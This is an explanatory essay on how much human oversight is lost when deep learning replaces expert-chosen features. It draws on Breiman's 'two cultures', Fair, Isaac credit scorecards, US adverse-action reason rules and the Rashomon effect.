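# What oversight is lost when domain experts stop choosing model features

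## What choosing features means, and the two cultures of statistics

A predictive model is a rule that uses a description of a case to predict something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The quantities that make up the description, such as income, age and the number of missed payments, are called *features*. For most of the history of statistics, people chose the features, often with help from a *domain expert* who knew the subject, such as a doctor or a credit analyst. In deep learning, the family of methods behind current image recognition and language models, the features come from training, the automatic process that fits a model to examples of raw material such as pixels or text. Choosing the features gave people several ways to steer a model, and it is an open question how many of those ways remain in deep learning.

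### Features, labels and the test set

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats a case as a list of numbers, *x*, called features, from which to predict a value, *y*. The *y* on record for a past case is its *label*. The whole set of features is the *representation*, and it determines which cases count as similar. For example, a computer stores a photograph as a grid of colour intensities, which is enough to draw it on a screen. But if the picture is shifted slightly to one side, the new list of numbers can be very different from the old one, even if any person would call the two pictures the same. A tally of the colours in each region changes much less. Neither list is the true description of the photograph, so a person or a procedure has to choose which to use.

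In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) recalled a 1970s project from his years as a statistical consultant that shows how a person chooses features. The US Environmental Protection Agency was sampling thousands of chemical compounds a year for toxicity. Measuring a compound's mass spectrum was fast and cheap, but a trained chemist needed a long time to work out the chemical structure from it, and the agency could not find or pay for enough chemists. Many toxic compounds contain halogens, the group of elements that includes chlorine, so the agency funded an attempt to predict from the spectrum alone whether a compound contained chlorine.

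A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into fragments and sorts the fragments by weight. The resulting spectrum lists how many fragments there are of weight 1, of weight 2, and so on up to the weight of the whole molecule. Since the molecules in the database weighed anything from 30 to over 10,000 units, the lists had very different lengths, and the standard methods that Breiman tried first were hard to adapt to that. He then used chemists' knowledge of the marks chlorine leaves in a spectrum to design 1,500 yes-or-no questions that apply to a spectrum of any length. The paper does not list the questions, but one could be whether the spectrum has a tall peak and another about a third as high two units further on. A fragment with one chlorine atom tends to leave this pair because chlorine atoms come in two common weights, 35 and 37, in a ratio of about three to one.

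The answers to the 1,500 questions were the features, and the known presence or absence of chlorine was the label. The model was a *decision tree*, a sequence of questions in which each answer determines either the next question or the final prediction. Breiman randomly drew 25,000 of the database's 30,000 compounds as the *training set* and kept the other 5,000 as the *test set*. The algorithm built the tree from the training set, selecting which questions to use and in what order. On the test set, the tree was right 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for compounds without.

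A score like that holds for cases that resemble the test set. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, grants that this is a fair assumption in much of technology and business, but calls it "staggeringly strange in most scientific settings", where researchers want results that hold under new conditions. In another project, forecasting ozone in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables, Breiman trained on five years of data and tested on the two years set aside at the end. That comes closer to real use than a random draw does. (The ozone forecasts failed anyway, with too many false alarms.)

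### The two cultures

Breiman told these stories as part of a criticism of his own profession. He pictured nature as a box that takes in inputs *x* and produces a response *y*. The analyst wants to predict *y* or to learn how the box works.

Statisticians in what he called the data modeling culture begin by assuming that a particular random process sits inside the box. The most familiar assumption is the linear model,

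*y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₘ*x*ₘ + ε,

in which the response is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, ε. The statistician estimates the weights from the data and then interprets them. To check the model, he or she runs goodness-of-fit tests, which ask whether the assumed process could plausibly have produced the data, and inspects the residuals, the gaps between the model's values and the observed ones. The outcome is a yes or a no.

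Members of the algorithmic modeling culture treat the process that links *x* to *y* as unknown. They look for any function of *x* that predicts *y* well, such as a decision tree or a neural network, and check its accuracy on cases that weren't used to build it. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modeling culture, and that the algorithmic culture included the other 2% and many people in other fields.

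Breiman's main complaint was that conclusions from a data model are about the model's mechanism, and apply to nature only if the two match. He described a study of faculty salaries that fitted a linear model with gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The weight on gender was significant at the 5% level, and readers took this as strong evidence of discrimination, although the study had barely checked whether a linear process could have produced the salaries. The standard checks might not have helped, because when Breiman simulated data with seven inputs and a known amount of curvature, the tests did not reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme.

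Not all the statisticians who replied in the same journal issue were persuaded. David Cox objected that people often need predictions under conditions quite unlike those that produced the data, such as what would happen to cancer rates if doctors cut their use of X-rays by 10%. He considered such predictions hazardous without some understanding of the underlying process. Bradley Efron disputed the 2% figure, which was a guess, and said the "prediction culture" was much bigger, at least around Stanford.

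The division has since become a less accurate description of who does what. He and Wang (2021), in *Comments on "Two Cultures"*, counted the articles that used the phrase "prediction error" in a leading statistics journal and found 16 in 1998–2000 and 86 in 2018–2020. Mentch and Hooker (2021), in *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, go further and argue that Breiman confused data models in general with the narrow kind that fixes a formula in advance. One can assume that *y* equals some unknown function of *x* plus noise, which is a data model, and estimate the function with an algorithm. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) also describes the contrast as having become less clean. These objections seem right. Breiman's criterion, "are you modeling the inside of the box or not?", may no longer sort statisticians, but it is still a usable way to sort models.

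### Two questions that the division runs together

Breiman's distinction between data modeling and algorithmic modeling doesn't depend on who chose the features. The chlorine tree doesn't model how spectra arise, and Breiman judged it only by its test-set score, so it is clearly an algorithmic model. But every feature in it came from a person's knowledge of chemistry. Someone who takes data modeling to mean that people choose the features, and algorithmic modeling to mean that the machine finds them, can't classify this tree.

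It helps, then, to ask what kind of model a model is and who chose its representation. (Kass draws a similar distinction. He notes that Breiman's algorithmic culture combines an algorithmic style of analysis with judging models by their predictions, and that the two are worth considering separately.) The answers combine in four ways.

| | A person chooses the representation | Training finds the representation |
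|---|---|---|
| **Data model** | Regression on chosen variables: a heart-risk score based on age, smoking and blood pressure | Statistical model with learned hidden factors: a few underlying abilities estimated from exam marks |
| **Algorithmic model** | Forest of trees on chosen variables: predicting which hepatitis patients survive from 19 medical variables | Deep network on raw pixels: detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays |

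Breiman compared two models from the left-hand column, using records of 155 hepatitis patients, each described by the same 19 variables. Logistic regression, a standard data model for yes–no outcomes, misclassified 17.4% of the patients held back for testing. A random forest, which grows many decision trees with some randomness in each and combines their predictions by majority vote, misclassified 12.3%. Guessing that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Switching to the random forest cut the errors by almost a third without changing who had chosen the features. A doctor who distrusted one of the 19 variables could have removed it from either model.

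Hidden factors, in the top right cell, are much older than deep learning. *An Overview on Data Representation Learning* (Zhong, Wang and Dong, 2016) traces methods that learn a representation from data back about a hundred years. In factor analysis, for example, a statistician assumes that pupils' marks in a dozen subjects come from a few underlying abilities plus noise, and estimates those abilities from the marks. This is a data model in the full sense, but nobody specifies the abilities beforehand. The statistician may name them afterwards, calling one "verbal", for example.

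The columns are two ends of a range. Breiman was enthusiastic about methods that generate features in bulk. For example, starting with 30 variables and adding all their products up to the fourth degree gives about 40,000 features. A person wrote the rule that generates them but will never look at most of them. A deep network, by contrast, can start with a short list of variables that any doctor would recognise and build its own combinations from them. So we can't tell from the label "algorithmic", or even "deep", how much a person decided about what goes into a model.

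### Five controls

Someone who chooses features can do five things with them, and whether oversight is lost can be asked of each one separately.

- *Exclude* a feature, that is, keep it out of the model. A US lender may not turn people down for being single, even if data show that single people repay less often, according to a federal report cited by Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*. The obvious first step is to leave marital status out.
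- *Define* it: decide what the feature means and how to measure it. "Mathematical ability" might be the score in a particular exam or a teacher's grade, and a school that uses it to place pupils has to pick.
- *Constrain* its effect on the score. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, wants the predicted risk of reoffending to fall with age and then level off. A linear model cannot do this, but an additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and sums the curves, can. Engineers at the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac imposed comparable rules on records of late payment decades ago.
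- *Read* its effect. Breiman once showed Colorado judges a decision tree for delays in criminal trials, in which one branch separated off "District N" for its longer delays. On the way out he heard one judge tell another that he had known those people were dragging their feet.
- *Correct* its value in a single case. Rudin's team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' trouble tickets and from electrical records that went back to the 1880s. Because the models were simple, power engineers could discuss them, and their comments helped the team to find faults in the data. An engineer who knows that the entry for one manhole is wrong can likewise replace it and get a new score for that manhole.

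Different people hold these powers. Whoever builds the model excludes, defines and constrains, for every case at once. A doctor or loan officer who uses the finished model can only read and correct, and the patient or applicant often depends on them to do both. All five powers require a feature that somebody can identify and explain.

### How feature choice moved into training

Researchers had practical reasons for wanting to stop choosing features by hand. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) observed in *Representation Learning* that much of the work of applying machine learning went into designing features. They saw this as a way to use human ingenuity and prior knowledge to make up for algorithms that could not extract the relevant information themselves. Designing features by hand was slow, and they wanted methods that depended on it less, so that people could build new applications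 faster and make progress towards artificial intelligence. In deep learning, a model learns several layers of features, each built on the one below. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) dates the start of this research to the work of a few groups in 2006.

The turn came in computer vision. Until 2012, according to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), fixed procedures computed most image representations, and a new set of feature functions was a recognised subject for a research paper. One well-known set, histograms of oriented gradients, tallies the directions of edges in each patch of an image. The field's main contest was the ImageNet challenge, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples. An entry's error rate was the share of photographs for which its five best guesses did not include the right category. The 2010 winner used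 features that people had designed and had an error rate of 28.2%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Dotan and Milli report that nobody entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, and that the best error rate by then was 25.8%. In 2012 a network named AlexNet reached 16.4%. According to the contest's own history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), AlexNet had 60 million adjustable parameters and worked directly from the red, green and blue values of the pixels. Nearly every entry was a deep network by 2014, and by 2017 the winning error rate was 2.25%, compared with roughly 5% for a trained human.

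Computer vision lost less here than it might seem. People gave up the power to define the features, but the features that deep networks replaced had never been easy for an outsider to read. Vision engineers had designed them, and a radiologist could not have done much with a tally of edge directions. AlexNet's lowest layer even learned filters that resemble some of the traditional ones.

Dotan and Milli also warn against treating the 2012 ImageNet result as neutral evidence for deep networks. Deep networks had won four other vision competitions in the preceding sixteen months without transforming the field. ImageNet was far larger than earlier datasets, which suited deep networks, and the researchers who adopted it as their benchmark chose to measure progress by accuracy where data and computing power are plentiful. Entries earned no credit for letting a person exclude or correct a feature.

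The change did not reach every kind of problem. Rudin separates problems like vision, where the input nearly determines the label (a photograph of a chair shows a chair), from noisy ones such as reoffending or equipment failure, where two cases with the same description can turn out differently. She argues that complex networks dominate images and language but have made no progress on many of the noisy problems, where people still choose the variables. The evidence from medicine is less clear-cut. He and Wang cite a deep model of heart disease that scored 0.94 for women and 0.96 for men on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, while a conventional regression scored at most 0.79 and 0.75. This does not refute Rudin's claim, which is about carefully optimised simple models rather than conventional regressions, but it leaves room for doubt about how long models with chosen variables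 will remain competitive.

There are roughly four views on how this affects oversight. Some people see choosing features as a form of control that regulators and lenders use every day and that we should be slow to give up. Sceptics reply that expert-chosen features never gave as much control as promised, partly because of what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well, so the features in any one of them may reveal little about the world. A third group accepts that people no longer pick the features and holds that control has moved to the data, labels and rewards used in training. A fourth group favours a compromise in which people set a structure, such as a list of named concepts or a rule about which way a score may move, and the model is trained within it.

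## First view: choosing features is a working form of control

People have steered credit scoring by choosing its features since the 1960s, and the business has been profitable throughout. Those who see feature choice as a working form of control can cite this record, which Bruce Hoadley, a researcher at the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, described in 2001. They can also cite an argument that David Cox, the British statistician behind the standard model of survival times, made in the same journal issue in his reply to Breiman.

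### Predicting under changed conditions

Cox conceded that a purely empirical black box is sometimes the better choice when new cases closely resemble the data, as in short-term economic forecasting or flood warnings, though he said this went "somewhat against the grain".

Cox's objection was about predictions for new conditions. Besides the question about cutting X-rays, he mentioned the UK epidemic of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease. In 2001 there were few past cases to learn from. A forecast depended on things like the disease's incubation period and how many people had eaten infected beef. This information had to come from people who knew about the disease, because no test set could supply it.

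Cox therefore judged models by requirements he drew up with Nanny Wermuth in 1996. A model should connect with background knowledge and earlier work, and hint at a process that could have generated the data. Its main parameters should have "individual clear subject-matter interpretations". It should describe random variation well enough to give a meaningful margin of error, and it should fit adequately. Fit comes last on the list, and Cox did not treat it as the main ground for choosing a model. He also wanted statisticians to avoid automatic variable selection, or at least to examine carefully how it affects the conclusions.

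The X-ray question shows why it helps if a parameter means something. Suppose one parameter is the extra cancer risk per unit of radiation. A radiologist can judge whether that risk will stay the same when doctors order fewer scans, but nobody could make that judgement about a single weight deep inside a neural network. The risk should stay the same, since it depends on human tissue and not on hospital policy, so the forecaster can lower the dose and leave the parameter alone.

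Lenders face a similar problem. Their data describe customers they accepted under past policies and in a past economy, but they use the model to decide about next year's applicants.

### How Fair, Isaac built a scorecard

Hoadley's example, which he simplified, is the monthly scoring of credit card accounts. The inputs are a customer's bills and payments over the last 12 months, which makes 24 numbers. The label, *y*, is 1 if the customer stays out of serious arrears for the next six months and 0 otherwise. The score estimates the logarithm of the odds:

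*f*(*x*) = log [ Pr(*y* = 1 | *x*) / Pr(*y* = 0 | *x*) ].

The engineers turned the 24 numbers into new monthly series, such as how many months behind the customer was at each point. From these they computed named quantities, which the company called characteristics. One was the number of times a customer had fallen more than two months behind in the past six months. This could produce thousands of characteristics, which the engineers cut to about 100. They then used a short sequence of questions, like a decision tree, to divide the customers into about ten segments. Within each segment they divided each characteristic into about ten ranges, called attributes, and gave each attribute a number of points. This produced about 10,000 features (100 characteristics × 10 segments × 10 attributes).

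An analyst can oversee even 10,000 features. Each customer belongs to one segment and falls into one range of each characteristic, so any one score is a sum of at most about 100 numbers, each with a name. The analyst can print the list and go through it.

A computer chose the points. It looked for those that best separated good payers from bad ones, as measured by a quantity called divergence:

2 × (mean score of good payers − mean score of bad payers)² / (variance among good payers + variance among bad payers).

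Divergence is large when the two groups' average scores are far apart and the scores within each group vary little. The engineers judged the formula by its performance on a test sample. They did not test whether individual weights were statistically significant, and nobody claimed that the formula was correct. Hoadley therefore rightly counted Fair, Isaac as part of the algorithmic culture. People can keep control over features without accepting Cox's view that a model should represent the underlying process.

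The engineers restricted and adjusted the points the computer assigned, which Hoadley called "score engineering", partly to satisfy clients and the law and partly to keep the model accurate as conditions changed. They forced some effects to run in one direction, so that a worse record of arrears could never raise the score (modern software can impose such monotone constraints automatically). They shrank the weights of some characteristics towards zero and enlarged those of others to make up for known weaknesses in the data. They also kept the models as small as performance allowed. Hoadley recommended that no variable be much more important than the rest, so that the model would still work if one variable's relationship to repayment changed. Lawyers and regulators had to approve some scorecards before they could be used, which Hoadley said required "super interpretability".

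Fair, Isaac addressed Cox's worry about changed conditions by monitoring its models and rebuilding some of the main ones every 18 to 24 months, rather than by using a theory of why people default. Between rebuilds it relied on score engineering, such as a rule that more arrears must not raise a customer's score. Hoadley pointed out that a test sample usually reflects only the current population. The rule about arrears comes from outside the sample, so it can still hold after the population has changed.

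### The five controls on a small scorecard

Here is an invented scorecard for customers who ask for a higher credit limit. A customer needs 150 points.

| Characteristic | Points |
|---|---|
| Late payments in the past year | none: 80; one: 50; two: 10; three or more: 10 |
| Share of the credit limit in use | under 30%: 70; 30–79%: 45; 80% or more: 15 |
| Years since the account opened | under two: 20; two to seven: 35; eight or more: 50 |
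| Usual share of the monthly bill paid | under 10%: 15; 10–99%: 30; all of it: 60 |

One applicant has two late payments on record, uses half of her credit limit, opened her account three years ago and usually pays a fifth of the bill. She gets 10 + 45 + 35 + 30 = 120 points, and the bank refuses her application.

Suppose an early draft had a fifth row, which gave fewer points to customers with income from public assistance. US law forbids lenders from discriminating on that basis, so the bank *excludes* the feature by deleting the row and re-estimating the points for the other rows. The remaining rows may still carry some of the same information. The bank also has to *define* a late payment. A one-day threshold gives a customer who forgets a bill over a weekend the same record as someone who stops paying for a month, while a 30-day threshold puts them in different ranges.

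In the data, customers with two late payments earned 5 points and those with three or more earned 25. This odd pattern could easily arise if the bank had already closed the accounts of its worst payers and kept only the customers who had recovered. The bank *constrains* the effect so that points can never rise with the number of late payments, and the best fit under this constraint gives both groups 10. The bank is also about to offer cards to recent immigrants, for whom a new account isn't much of a warning sign, so it cuts the spread of points for account age from 60 to 30.

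Any loan officer can *read* the result and see that late payments can move a score by 70 points, while the age of the account can move it by only 30. If the applicant shows that one of her late payments was the bank's own mistake, the officer can also *correct* the entry. She then has one late payment, worth 50 points, and a total of 160. The bank raises her limit without having to retrain the model.

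### The Fat Scorecard

This kind of control would be less attractive if it made predictions much worse. Breiman thought that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict, and Hoadley responded with his own experiment.

Hoadley was trying to improve on the company's segmented scorecards by building one good scorecard for all customers and then adding small adjustments for particular groups. He had 36 characteristics to choose from, while a typical scorecard used about 15. He fitted the points by logistic regression and found that every model with between 27 and 36 characteristics did equally well on the test sample, so he kept the smallest, which had 27 characteristics and 162 weights. None of the adjustments for particular groups improved it, and he began to call it the Fat Scorecard.

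On the test sample, the Fat Scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had already trained on the same data. Hoadley also had test samples from one, two and three years later, which is rare. On all four samples, the Fat Scorecard beat a more traditional, thinner scorecard, so the extra characteristics had not merely fitted the quirks of one year.

This is good evidence that people can name every feature in a model without losing accuracy, but it is narrow. Hoadley worked for a company that sold scorecards, called his reply "anecdotal" and gave no error rates. He didn't claim that the result would hold for every data set. The network was tiny by later standards, and repayment is the kind of noisy problem on which, according to Rudin, complex models have little advantage. Hoadley also didn't report how the network did on the later samples, so we can't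 tell whether named features held up better over time than learned ones, as we would expect from Cox's argument.

Cox might not have liked the Fat Scorecard much either. Only one of its 162 weights was statistically significant at the 5% level, and Hoadley called their confidence intervals useless. A likely reason is that many characteristics overlapped. If two of them both measure lateness, the data may show clearly that lateness matters but not how to divide the points between them. So you can't learn much about borrowers from the individual weights, although they still describe exactly how the model scores them. That description is enough for someone who wants to control the model, but not for someone who wants to learn why people default, and the sceptics have a strong case on that point.

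Hoadley also joked about a "Ping-Pong theorem": if Breiman saw the performance of Fair, Isaac's best model, he could beat it with a random forest, and if Fair, Isaac saw the forest's performance, it could beat that with a bigger scorecard. Hoadley inferred that for any important variable there is an equally accurate model without it. He was boasting from experience and offered no proof. But if this is even roughly true, a lender can often exclude a feature that people object to with little loss of accuracy.

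### Reasons for refusing credit

US law gives some of these controls to people whom lenders turn down. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, religion, sex, marital status and several other characteristics. Since amendments in 1976, it has also required them to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, close an account or decline to raise a credit limit. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, sets out the detailed rules.

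The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) lists the purposes that Congress and the courts have given for this duty. Lenders who know they must explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate. Applicants who learn the reasons can try to improve their credit, or point out that the lender relied on wrong information. *Read* and *correct* controls serve these last two purposes.

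A lender may not simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the qualifying score. If it uses a scoring system, the reasons it gives must be factors "actually scored in the system", and it must include every principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see how the car relates to repayment. But the lender doesn't have to explain further. In its official commentary, the CFPB accepts "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence", and adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

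A scorecard suits these rules well because each row already has a name that the lender can put in a letter, while a feature learned by a neural network usually doesn't. Still, the rules don't quite require people to design the features. If a network takes 24 bills and payments as inputs, the lender could in principle cite a missed payment in March, but it would need a reliable way of dividing the network's score among its inputs.

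In the circular, the CFPB made no exception for lenders who have no such method. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons applies to every credit decision, whatever the technology, so a lender may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving them. A lender also cannot use its failure to understand its own model as an excuse.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, together with 66 other guidance documents. The withdrawal was "not necessarily final", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). It removed the agency's published reading of the law, but the statute, Regulation B and the official commentary still required accurate, specific reasons in late 2026.

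Other protections have weakened. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, none of which alters the duty to give reasons. The most important for scoring models is the end of the "effects test", under which a lender could break the rules unintentionally through a neutral-looking policy that shut out one group far more often than others. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the changes on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

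Bank supervisors have also moved towards looser guidance. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, rescinded its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models and its 2011 guidance on model risk. Its replacement, *Model Risk Management* (2026), sets no enforceable standards and leaves out generative AI. In November the OCC added a framework for examiners that covers AI in credit decisions. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC holds that AI does not change a bank's legal duties, but that its opacity may make an outcome harder to explain. This framework is not binding either, though Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that banks usually follow such guidance closely. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog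 says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the campaign group Better Markets objected that the framework does not address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason.

Colorado, by contrast, will require banks from 1 January 2027 to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data it used to deny them a loan, and give them a way to correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state has since adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

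The European Union requires more explanation than Regulation B does. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts how a mobile operator refused an Austrian woman a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people in her position must be able to understand which of their data went into the assessment and how the company used them, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough.

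### Whether the stated reason is the real one

None of this helps much if the reasons in the letter are not the real ones. With a complex model, a lender can get them wrong in good faith, for example by using a *post-hoc explanation*, a method that approximates the model after the fact and takes the reasons from the approximation. In a note to its 2022 circular, the CFPB warned that lenders must be able to check such approximations, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. The first view seems clearly right on this point, because a scorecard needs no approximation. Its points determine the decision, and anyone who has the card and the applicant's record can add them up.

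Some choices remain even then, such as what to compare the applicant with. Compared with a perfect score, the applicant in the example above lost 70 points for late payments, 30 for paying only part of her bill, 25 for her use of the limit and 15 for the age of her account. Her two main reasons are therefore late payments and part-payment. But the bank might instead compare her with a typical successful applicant. If that person had no late payments and used little of the limit, but matched her on part-payment and account age, her second reason would be her use of the limit, and part-payment would drop out. Both letters would be accurate. Because the "principal reasons" depend partly on the comparison, a regulator who wants consistent letters would have to specify one.

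Another objection is that the factors on a scorecard may not cause default. Late payments, for example, may stand in for a lost job. Hoadley suspected that some characteristics in the Fat Scorecard were surrogates for combinations of variables missing from the model. As the rule about the age of the car shows, US law requires lenders to disclose the factors they scored, whether or not those factors cause default. An applicant who learns from the letter that her old car counted against her can check that the lender has the right car, but she shouldn't conclude that buying a newer one would make her a safer borrower.

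A lender can also give an accurate reason for a refusal while hiding a bad motive, because it could have chosen the feature as a proxy for something the law forbids it to use. The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can be such proxies, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported. The refused applicant would receive a truthful letter about her rental history and could not detect the problem, which appears only when someone compares refusals across groups. Named features make any gap between groups easier to investigate, because an examiner can remove rental history from the scorecard and see whether the gap shrinks.

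## Second view: expert-chosen features never gave the control they promised

A refusal letter based on a scorecard lists the rows where the applicant actually lost points. But the lender could probably have built a different scorecard that predicted repayment equally well, and the letter would then have listed other rows. Sceptics of feature choice infer from this that people learn less from named features than it seems. Some of them add that models that learn always end up outperforming models built on human knowledge, and others that the names of a model's variables explain nothing.

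### Why passing the tests proves little

Conclusions from a data model apply to the world only if the model matches it, and Breiman thought the usual checks could not show that it does. He cited theoretical work by Bickel, Ritov and Stoker to explain why goodness-of-fit tests had missed the curvature in his seven-input simulation. A test designed to detect every kind of misfit at once has little power to detect any of them. William Cleveland, one of the founders of residual analysis, admitted at a Berkeley seminar in 1993 that it could not uncover a poor fit in more than four or five dimensions. Once an analyst has added or deleted variables after looking at the data, the goodness-of-fit tests no longer apply.

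The tests also give only a yes or no answer. If two statisticians build different models of the same data and both models pass, the tests can't show which is better. Breiman expected many models to pass when there are more than a few variables.

### Thirty variables and three equations

Breiman named this multiplicity of good models the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses to an incident report the same facts but tell very different stories. In his simplest example, an analyst with 30 variables wants the best linear equation that uses five of them. The number of possible sets of five is

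30! / (5! × 25!) = 142,506,

or about 140,000 in Breiman's rounding. The analyst usually keeps the equation with the smallest sum of squared residuals. But there are generally many others within 1% of it. Breiman gave three equations to show what they might look like:

1. *y* = 2.1 + 3.8*x*₃ − 0.6*x*₈ + 83.2*x*₁₂ − 2.1*x*₁₇ + 3.2*x*₂₇
2. *y* = −8.9 + 4.6*x*₅ + 0.01*x*₆ + 12.0*x*₁₅ + 17.5*x*₂₁ + 0.2*x*₂₂
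3. *y* = −76.7 + 9.3*x*₂ + 22.0*x*₇ − 13.2*x*₈ + 3.4*x*₁₁ + 7.2*x*₂₈

Only *x*₈ appears in more than one of the three equations, and its weight is −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other. If the variables are on similar scales, an expert who saw only the first equation would want to discuss *x*₁₂, which does not appear in the other two.

Researchers now call the whole collection of near-best models a Rashomon set. In the definition given in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), it contains every model *f* whose loss *L*, a measure of error, is within a tolerance ε of the best one found:

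*L*(*f*) ≤ (1 + ε) × *L*(best).

In Breiman's example, ε is 0.01. Some definitions measure the error on the training data and others on unseen data, according to *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025). Breiman found the effect with both.

Learned models have the same problem. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get quite a different decision tree with almost the same test error. The tree he showed the Colorado judges might have had different branches if a few cases had been missing. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, with different random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

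As with the Fat Scorecard, a loan officer can read how the model scores an applicant but can't learn from it what matters for repayment, because many different models are equally accurate (the Rashomon effect). But having so many models to choose from also makes it easier to exclude an objectionable variable, as Hoadley suggested, or to insist on sensible curves. Rudin has built a whole approach on this.

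Restricting a model has its own trap, because a variable's effect depends on which other variables are present. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives the example of flu vaccination, which can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model includes things like old age. Here are some invented numbers for people who caught flu:

| | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
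|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | 80 of 800 (10%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Under 65 | 1 of 100 (1%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| Everyone | 81 of 900 (9%) | 48 of 1,100 (4.4%) |

Vaccinated people do better in both age groups. But most of them are old, so a model without age gives vaccination a positive weight, as if the vaccine doubled the risk. A doctor might sensibly require that vaccination never raise the predicted risk. That constraint does no harm if the model includes age, but without age it forces the weight to zero and removes the model's only information about who is old. Experts who constrain one feature therefore need to know which other features the model uses.

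### The hepatitis patients

Breiman's best evidence against using a data model to judge which variables are important comes from his analysis of hepatitis patients. A random forest predicted their survival better than logistic regression did, and it identified different variables as important.

For logistic regression, Breiman used the standard measure of importance, which divides each variable's weight by its standard error. Variables 7 and 11 ranked highest. For the forest, he shuffled the values of one variable at a time among patients left out of a given tree's training data and recorded how much the error rose. By this measure, the important variables were 12 and 17. He then checked both results by building models from those variables alone.

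| Variables in the model | Error, logistic regression | Error, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 17.4% | 12.3% |
| 7 and 11 | 22.9% | not reported |
| 12 only | 15.7% | 14.3% |
| 17 only | 19.3% | 14.3% |

Guessing that every patient survives gives an error of 20.6%, and the two variables that logistic regression ranked highest predicted less accurately than that by themselves. Variable 12, which was not in its top two, predicted better alone than all 19 variables together. Anyone who read the regression in the usual way would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which variables mattered.

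Using variables 12 and 17 together in the forest was no better than using either alone, because they are highly correlated. Breiman refers to them only by number. In the data set's documentation, 12 is ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, and 17 is albumin, a protein that the liver makes. A liver specialist would expect them to be correlated, since low albumin is one of the causes of ascites.

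This also helped Breiman explain an older puzzle. Peter Gregory of Stanford Medical School had analysed the same patients and settled on variables 6, 12, 14 and 19. Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron then drew 500 random samples from the 155 patients, allowing repeats, and chose variables again for each sample. None of Gregory's four was chosen in more than 60% of the samples, so they concluded that nobody should take his list too seriously. Breiman replied that 12 and 17 can substitute for each other. A procedure that picks one will usually leave out the other, so each looks unreliable even if the pair is reliable. One or the other was chosen in seven of the ten samples that Diaconis and Efron printed.

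The evidence is thinner than the percentages suggest. Only 32 of the 155 patients died. An error rate of 17.4% is about 27 patients and 12.3% is about 19, so the forest misclassified about eight fewer. Breiman averaged over 100 random splits, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky split, but every split used the same patients. Shuffling also creates very unlikely patients, such as those with severe ascites and perfectly healthy albumin, and the forest has to extrapolate to them. Later research found that this can greatly exaggerate the importance of correlated variables. However, the single-variable models don't rely on shuffling, and they support Breiman's choice.

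Efron was not convinced. He wrote that variable 12 or 17 appeared in 60% of the full set of samples, while variable 19, a biopsy result, appeared in 59%. He asked in what sense any of them was "important" or "not important". He added that Gregory had wanted to understand the disease as well as predict deaths. The post office is happy with any program that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but most statistical surveys are done to find causes.

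Efron also warned that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers put less work into "the dull old standard". That seems a fair criticism here. Breiman had developed random forests himself and set them against a plain logistic regression with all 19 variables. Cutting that regression down to variable 12 closes a third of the gap. (In Breiman's defence, it was the forest that led him to try it.)

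In his rejoinder, Breiman agreed that people often want causes, but said a model that barely beats the baseline can't be trusted to find them. The more accurately a model predicts, the more faith he would put in the variables it "fingers as important". He also admitted that the meaning of importance had puzzled him on and off for a long time, and that there was still no satisfactory theory of it. For instance, if a variable is important when deleting it hurts accuracy, neither of two close substitutes counts as important.

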